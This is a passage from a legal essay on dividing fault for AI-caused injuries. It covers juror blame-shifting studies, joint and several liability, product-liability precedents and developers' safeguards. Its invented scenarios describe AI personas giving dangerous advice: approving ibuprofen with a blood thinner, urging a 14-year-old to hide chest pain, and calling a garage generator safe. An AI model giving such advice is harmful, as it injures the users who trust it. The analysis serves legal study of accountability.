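The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI system does, which Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to. The lower figure can miss obvious cases. Suppose a juror assigns 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 25 to the user, 65 to the AI system and none to the company. Removing the AI system's share and scaling the rest up to 100 percent gives the victim about 29 percent and the user about 71. This counts as no leakage under the lower measure, even though the company bears none of the blame.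 The higher and lower figures are best treated as answers to different questions, and a court would have to decide which starting point is fair before calling the extra blame a mistake.

Some of the shift may also be unrelated to the AI system. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the system still on the list, so the study can't separate the effect of removing it from participants changing their minds. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because the researchers showed participants their earlier answers.

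### What a percentage point costs

The writer whose manuscript leaked lost $100,000. Under Juror A's verdict, the writer bears 10 percent of the fault, the company 55 percent and the editor 35 percent.

| Rules | Company owes | Editor owes | Author collects if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $55,000 | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | Up to $90,000 | Up to $90,000 | $90,000 |
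| Contributory negligence, with either rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Comparative negligence takes the author's 10 percent off the award, leaving $90,000. If joint and several liability makes the company pay all of that, the company can seek the editor's $35,000 share from him and loses that money only if he cannot pay. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing. Maryland still applies that rule to negligence claims, but not to strict liability claims.

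Under comparative negligence with several liability, each percentage point of fault that shifts from the company to the author saves the company $1,000 and reduces the author's award by the same amount. If the point shifts to the editor instead, the editor owes that $1,000, and the author loses it if the editor can't pay. Joint and several liability protects the author from the editor's inability to pay, but not from a reduction for his own fault. Under contributory negligence, the author recovers nothing if he bears even one point of fault.

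Many states compromise by setting a threshold. In some, a defendant must pay the others' shares only if its own share is at least 51 percent. The table below shows what the author would collect under each juror's verdict if the editor had no money and the state used comparative negligence.

| | Several liability | Joint and several from 51% | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A (company 55%) | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
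| Juror B (company 47%) | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Juror C (company 30%) | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Jurors A and B began with the same view of the case but ended 8 percentage points apart on the company's share of the fault. With a threshold of 51 percent, that difference costs the author $43,000. Other states apply a threshold to the victim, who recovers nothing if he or she bears half the fault or more. If a verdict in the weight-loss case matched the average and put 64.3 percent of the fault on the friend, he would recover nothing in such a state. Without the threshold, he could recover up to $35,700.

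The AI LEAD Act would not settle which column applies. When a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, it would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The words "jointly and severally liable" suggest that the company owes $90,000, but the rest of the phrase suggests $55,000.

### Do jurors change the facts to reach a result?

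A juror who knows these rules might adjust the percentages to help a victim get paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the third phase by teaching about two-thirds of the participants a rule with a threshold and comparing them with participants who learned only rules without one.

Among answers that passed the attention check, only 10 of 258 from people who had learned a threshold rule crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from the comparison group. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they raised the share of answers on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 7.6).

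The people who crossed a threshold rarely mentioned money. One raised the company's fault from 10 to exactly 51 percent after assuming that the company had told the editor the manuscript would be safe, which the case description did not say. Another cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and gave the same reasons as before. Such adjustments may be rare, but these explanations suggest a judge would find it hard to detect them from what jurors say.

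The experiment gave participants only a mild temptation to cheat, because they did not know whether any defendant was poor and so had no particular reason to fear that the victim would go unpaid. Only 23 percent of the answers started near enough to the contributory negligence threshold to test that rule well. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Valerie Hans, which found no support for the simple idea that jurors punish companies for being rich. That counts against Judge Smith's complaint in *Hoover* that jurors soak the rich. The jurors in Hans's study held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but they were also suspicious of injured people.

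All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they worked alone after reading a paragraph about each accident, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then deliberate together. The study also taught participants to look for carelessness, while jurors in a strict liability case decide whether the product was defective. Most importantly for personas, a single company had both developed and deployed the system in each case, and nobody had written a character or trained an adapter. The results therefore can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer, a platform and a persona's author.

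### A proposal for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties cause a single injury by carelessly deploying or using generative AI. This would keep victims from losing money when jurors shift blame for the AI's output from a solvent company to a poor user. There is precedent for such an exception, since Nevada and Oregon generally hold defendants liable only for their own shares of the damages but make exceptions for some pollution cases.

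The researchers concede that their proposal could burden small AI companies and slow innovation. They also accept that it would not help victims when the blame shifts only to them, as it did in 24 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI.

The rule would also apply to users, so it could hurt people it isn't aimed at. Suppose a careless user owns a house and the company that ran the chatbot is bankrupt. A jury awards the victim $100,000 and finds the company 90 percent at fault and the user 10 percent. The victim could then collect the full $100,000 from the user. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring only companies to cover other defendants' shares.

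A simpler remedy would leave the AI system on the jury's form and have the judge add its share of fault to the company's. Courts already do something similar with employees. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 percent made the employer jointly and severally liable under a state rule with a 60 percent threshold. In the leaked manuscript case, this method would always produce Juror A's verdict from the first-phase answers and would keep the AI system's share of fault from being shifted to the author.

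Adding all the fault that jurors assign to "the AI" to the developer's share would work less well if someone else had configured the system. If a stranger's adapter removed the medic's caution, this method would hold the developer responsible for the stranger's change. To avoid that, the judge would have to ask jurors how much of the system's behaviour came from the base model and how much from the adapter.

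## The cases applied to personalization settings, merged personas and user-trained adapters

Before jurors can divide fault between a base model and an adapter, a judge must decide whether the developer can be liable at all after someone else has changed its product. The answers to six questions explain most of the results so far. The table leaves out cases such as *Micallef*, in which nobody changed the product, and its entries for *Garcia* and *Raine* rest on the families' allegations.

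| Case | Sound when supplied? | Safeguard defeated or option used? | Foreseeable change? | Warning when it mattered? | Who had control afterwards? | Did the victim make the change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robinson* | Yes | Defeated | Yes, the maker knew | None to the worker | Employer | No | Maker won |
| *Lopez* | Disputed | Option | Yes | Not at issue | Employer | No | Claim survived |
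| *Liriano* | Yes | Defeated | Yes, the maker knew | None about the guard | Employer | No | Warning claim only |
| *Hoover* | No | Removed after it had failed | A jury could say so | Yes, decals | Owner | No | Victim won |
| *Hood* | Yes | Defeated | Fairly predictable | Yes, seven | Owner | Yes | Maker won |
| *Brown* | Disputed | Defeated | Arguably | Not at issue | Employer | No | Maker won on causation |
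| *O'Neil* | Not the source of the dust | Parts replaced | Yes | None | Navy | No | Makers won |
| *Fasolas* | Disputed | Option left off | Yes | Inadequate from the rental company | Rental company | No | New trial for the maker |
| *Garcia* | Allegedly not | Option | Allegedly | Allegedly none | Platform | In small part | Settled |
| *Raine* | Allegedly not | Disputed | Allegedly | Terms and crisis referrals | OpenAI | Disputed | Pending |

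The machine makers all gave up control when they sold their products, so control can't explain why Reed-Prentice won and CNH lost. The outcomes depended on whether the safeguard was sound and whether somebody had deliberately defeated it. Character Technologies and OpenAI kept control of their products, which weakens any argument they might base on *Robinson*.

*Fasolas* concerns a safeguard that the buyer did not purchase. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days, and a nine-foot tree slid past its bucket into the open cab and killed him. Bobcat, the manufacturer, sold an $800 to $1,000 door kit that would have enclosed the cab, but the rental company had bought the loader without one. A jury awarded $1 million and assigned half the fault to the rental company and half to two Bobcat companies.

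In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc*, Chief Judge DiFiore ordered a new trial against Bobcat because the trial judge had not let the jury consider New York's exception for optional safety equipment. The exception protects a manufacturer if its product is reasonably safe without the equipment in some normal uses and the buyer knows the product thoroughly, knows the equipment is available and can weigh the risks of going without it.

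DiFiore held that a rental company can be such a buyer even though its customers face the danger. Judge Rivera dissented. According to Legal Newsline's *New York's highest court reverses $1 million ruling*, she thought that the renter was in the best position to weigh the danger but that nobody had shown he knew enough to do it. In AI, a platform that licenses a model and turns down one of the developer's filters is in the rental company's position.

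The three scenarios below are invented. California represents the states where foreseeability is decisive, and the European results assume that the new directive's rules apply.

### Invented scenario 1: a companion that takes its user's side

Nora, who takes a blood thinner, uses a companion service whose owner also trained the model. She sets her companion's tone to "always on my side" and switches on its memory, which over several months stores the name of her medicine and the fact that she hates being told to see a doctor. When she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, the companion tells her to go ahead, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

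In New York, Nora's design claim would probably reach a jury. She used controls that the company supplied, much as Lopez's employer used a detachable guard. *Pichardo v C.S. Brown Company, Inc*, a case about a badly repaired snowblower, describes the *Lopez* exception as covering products made to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature. A setting called "always on my side" arguably encourages such use. Nora would still need to present a feasible safer design, such as a companion that checks drug combinations whatever its tone. The jury could reduce her damages if a careful person would have read the leaflet.

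She would have a stronger case in California. Under Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a standard jury instruction, she would first offer evidence that she was using the companion in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The company would then have to prove that misuse caused her injury. That would be difficult, since people naturally ask about pills when a companion already has information on which ones they take. Under Justia's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009), her choice of settings could still count towards her share of the fault if it was a substantial factor in the injury.

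She would probably win in the European Union too. The company remains the manufacturer because it runs the service, even though she chose the settings, and its terms of use cannot limit its liability to her. A court could reduce the award for her carelessness.

The company's best argument is that Nora is complaining about one wrong sentence, and American courts have refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. It might add that she and the model shaped the companion together. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that human and machine contributions can become impossible to separate when a person works with an AI agent, although they think ordinary language models don't raise this problem. A companion with months of memories falls somewhere between an ordinary language model and an agent. But Nora does not have to trace who made it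 so agreeable. Her best argument is that the company, unlike Nora, could have kept a drug check running whatever tone was set.

### Invented scenario 2: a coach merged with a best friend

A platform licenses a model from a developer that offers a filter for users under 18. The platform turns the filter down because it interrupts role-play. Two of the platform's shared personas are popular. Coach Rex pushes people to train hard but tells anyone in pain to stop and find an adult. Pip is a loyal friend who keeps secrets and never talks about sport. Ben, a hobbyist, uses the platform's merge button to combine them and publishes the result. Leo, who is 14, tells the new character that his chest hurts. It urges him to finish his run and keep the pain secret, and he collapses.

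Leo changed nothing, so the misuse defence hardly applies. In New York, the platform would argue that it supplied two safe characters and that Ben made the dangerous one by merging them. It would also cite Section 230, although its own model wrote the reply. Leo's lawyer would answer that merging was a feature of the product and that the platform could have asked the merged character about chest pain before publishing it. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks arise when different suppliers' technology interacts, and appear only when somebody uses the finished system. Here only Ben and the platform could have tested the finished character. The claim against the platform would probably reach a jury.

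The developer has a better defence, because *Fasolas* closely fits its situation. The platform knew about the filter, the model might be reasonably safe without it on a service for adults, and the platform, rather than the developer, knew how many of its users were children. Leo's lawyer might be able to show that the developer never explained what the filter stopped, in which case the platform could not have weighed the risk.

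In California, the platform could ask the jury to assign part of the fault to Ben, as Justia's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability—Comparative Fault of Third Person* allows. It would not have a complete defence, because it provided the merge button and could hardly argue that merging was unforeseeable.

Leo's position is strongest in the EU, where Ben's conduct would not reduce what the platform owes and courts expect manufacturers to allow for how children behave. The developer, as a component maker, could still avoid liability by showing that the platform's design caused the defect. That defence would be harder to make if the model encouraged injured children to keep going no matter which persona it was playing.

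Ben faces a negligence claim at most, since he isn't in the business of selling characters. The argument against him is that he published a coach for strangers without first asking it any questions about injuries. He would say that he used an official tool as intended and assumed the platform had made it safe. That seems a fair assumption for a hobbyist, but his defense would be much weaker if he had ignored a notice telling him to test the result.

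### Invented scenario 3: a handyman adapter shared online

A company publishes its model's weights for free to attract customers to its paid hosting. Ines, a hobbyist, downloads them, trains an adapter on several hundred conversations with a blunt handyman, and posts it online. Tom, whom she has never met, runs the adapter on his laptop. During a power cut he asks whether he can run a petrol generator in the garage with the door half open. The base model would have warned him about carbon monoxide. The handyman persona tells him that will be fine, and a neighbour later finds Tom unconscious.

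In New York, the developer would rely on *Robinson* and argue that its safeguard worked until Ines trained it away. Tom's lawyer would rely on *Hoover*, because the developer invited people to train the model, and a safeguard that disappears during harmless training may have been inadequate from the start. According to the New York Court of Appeals, the prototype of the post-hole digger in *Hoover* had a metal shield, but the manufacturer switched to plastic after hearing that metal could damage other parts, and never tested whether it did. Tom's lawyer would look for a similar decision in the developer's files.

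Tom would still need to show that a safer design was feasible. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that research into safeguards robust enough for open models has not yet succeeded, so his design claim would probably fail in New York. He has a better chance with a claim that the developer should have warned adapter authors to retest for dangerous answers, if he can show that Ines would have followed the warning.

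A California jury is more likely to hear the whole case, because Ines's adapter was foreseeable and so doesn't give the developer a complete defence. The developer would cite *O'Neil* and argue that the adapter is somebody else's product. Tom would reply that the model helped produce every word of the answer.

Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a developer's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to suspect the university. The argument for holding the developer liable is somewhat stronger in Tom's case, because that developer gave its weights to everybody rather than choosing a partner it could reasonably trust.

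American strict liability might not apply to a free release. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably does when the developer seeks a commercial advantage, as this one does, and almost certainly doesn't otherwise. Negligence law applies in both cases, and to Ines as well. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated software to donated food. At common law, a donor's charitable motive makes no difference to liability, although legislatures have created limited protections. Ines would therefore owe strangers reasonable care, which might mean testing her handyman persona with a few dozen safety questions before posting it.

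In the EU, Ines falls outside the directive because she shared the adapter privately, though Tom could sue her under national negligence law. The directive probably covers the developer because it released the weights for business reasons. The developer would argue that the defect arose after release, when it no longer had control. Tom would answer that a court must consider the foreseeable effect of ordinary adapters. The developer would probably win unless Tom could show that its safeguards were unusually fragile compared with those of similar open models.

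### What a developer can do

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists duties that governments could impose on developers: testing whether likely modifications increase the danger, monitoring fine-tuning and withdrawing access, blocking fine-tuning above a set amount of computing power, or vetting customers before letting them modify a model. A developer can take many of these steps without waiting for a law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common in an industry.

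| Step | What it achieves legally | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards independent of the persona | Helps to show that the product was sound, and makes getting around them look like *Robinson* | Characters sometimes break role, and fiction writers and nurses meet unwanted caution |
| Bound the settings | Prevents the claim that the company sold a switch for turning off safety | Adults cannot choose to accept a risk, unless they prove their age or profession |
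| Test combinations | Provides evidence of care and reveals dangers before release | Little freedom, but some privacy if the tests use real memories |
| Warn when someone makes a change | Answers a failure-to-warn claim and puts the user closer to Hood | Interruptions, and a warning about someone's medicine reveals what the system knows |
| Keep version records | Lets experts rerun the conversation and separate the layers | Intimate conversations may end up in a lawsuit |
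| Correct or withdraw | Shows care after release and prevents further injuries | People lose characters they are attached to |

An independent safeguard can be a warning instead of a refusal. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used an answer for self-harm, it might make the model refuse far too often. Nora's companion could stay on her side and tell her, in the same warm voice, that ibuprofen and blood thinners are dangerous together. That would restrict her freedom very little. A blanket refusal to discuss medicines would send her to another service, perhaps one with no safeguard.

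Testing can produce evidence against the company. If an AI system flags a danger in its own logs, *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat the developer as knowing about it. That adds to the reason *Garcia* gave developers not to study dangers, and Ramakrishnan notes that their findings can also support punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. A developer that tests should record what it did about each failure, because a list of known dangers with no response would be especially damaging evidence before a jury.

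How much version records affect privacy depends on what they contain. A company could keep each version of the model, the persona's text and the user's settings for years, and delete conversations sooner unless someone reports an injury. Those records would show which product Nora was using but not what her companion had stored about her, so she might want to download that herself.

Withdrawal would work well in Leo's case, because the platform can take down the merged character within minutes and tell everyone who used it, but the developer in Tom's case can only publish better weights and a notice.

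### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Economists often argue that the law should place a loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose 200,000 people use companions like Nora's, and bad advice about medicines causes $1 million of harm a year. The company could prevent 90 percent of that harm for $100,000 by running a drug check under every persona. The users could prevent as much by checking each answer, which would take time worth $2 per person, or $400,000 in total.

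If the company bears the loss, it will spend $100,000 to avoid paying $900,000. If the users bear it, each faces an expected loss of $5 and can reduce it by $4.50 by spending $2 on checking. Well-informed users would therefore check, and together they would spend $300,000 more than the company would have. Users who did not know about the danger would not check.

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains an objection from the economist Ronald Coase with the example of a steam train whose sparks set fire to crops. The cheapest precaution might be for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. By Coase's reasoning, the law could put the loss on either side, because the railway and the farmer would bargain and settle on the cheapest precaution. A railway and one farmer might manage that, but Nora and 199,999 strangers cannot negotiate with a company over a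 danger that most of them have never heard of, so it matters a great deal here who bears the loss.

A user can sometimes prevent harm more easily than the developer can. Only Ines could have tested the handyman persona before releasing it, which would have taken her an hour. But the developer was the only one who could have made the base model harder to damage, so the law should give both a reason to act. A reply in the discussion of *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues against putting strict liability on any single party, because everyone else would then have no incentive to take precautions. Comparative fault is a rough way to keep several parties careful, though it does little to motivate a hobbyist with no money. The site where she listed her adapter could do more by asking for test results first.

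*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a different arrangement, in which a provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms and only those firms bear the cost of accidents. The paper assumes this because the provider does not fully control how the firms train and deploy the model. The provider still invests in safety to increase its profits, but it has no reason to prevent an injury that the firms would not pay to avoid. This is a weakness of the arrangement if the provider can prevent that injury for less than the firms can.

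Counting only accidents also leaves out the benefits of useful answers. John McGinnis raised this concern about strict liability. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for this reason, although the risk-utility test already lets jurors weigh those benefits.

### The incentive to give up control

A company that hosts its model keeps records, can correct mistakes and is easy to sue. If it publishes the weights instead, it can blame whoever modified them. Developers might therefore reduce their liability by choosing the more dangerous way to release a model.

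The difficulty of proof makes this worse. Ramakrishnan describes a cyberattack carried out with a downloaded model, where the victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used, whereas a hosted service would have logs. Suppose hosting a model would cause $5 million of provable harm, while publishing its weights would cause $8 million, of which victims could prove only a quarter. The developer would pay $5 million if it hosted the model and $2 million if it published the weights, so publishing would save it $3 million while causing $3 million more harm. Tom has better evidence than most victims, because he still has the model and the adapter on his laptop and can run the question again.

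The best reply is to treat publishing the weights as a decision that itself requires reasonable care. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that special treatment for open-source AI relies on the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, likewise wants openness to stay within ordinary legal and ethical limits. A developer knows at release that it can never recall the weights. A jury could consider whether the benefits justified giving up that power and what the developer had tested beforehand.

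Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly corrects the incentive, because a developer that picks the riskier kind of release without a good reason may be found careless. Strict liability lacks this correction. The correction still fails if victims cannot prove causation, but judges sometimes relax that requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan cites an opinion by Judge Calabresi, who used the same reasoning in Liriano.

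Legislators could go further, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does, by keeping the developer responsible for modifications that its release foreseeably enabled. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that such rules would discourage the development of open models, and reports that California, New York and three other states have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification. The objection deserves consideration because outside researchers need model weights for some kinds of safety research, and open models give people an alternative to a few large companies. Those benefits are a reason to judge each release on its merits, but they don't justify making Tom bear the whole cost of his injury if the developer could have made its safeguards tougher for very little money.

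*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that developers will always be able to protect closed models better than open ones. But it considers injury lawsuits a poor way to govern the development of the most advanced models, because judges and juries without expertise would set the first standards. It is more favourable to lawsuits over how people deploy and use AI, and the harm to Nora, Leo and Tom arose from deployment and use.

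A developer can also choose a middle option between the two kinds of release. Ramakrishnan describes structured access, in which trusted researchers might receive the full weights while the public uses the model through the developer's servers. Ines could still train her handyman persona on those servers, and the developer could test its answers about generators before anyone else asked about them. But she would need the developer's permission, and the developer could read the conversations she used for training.
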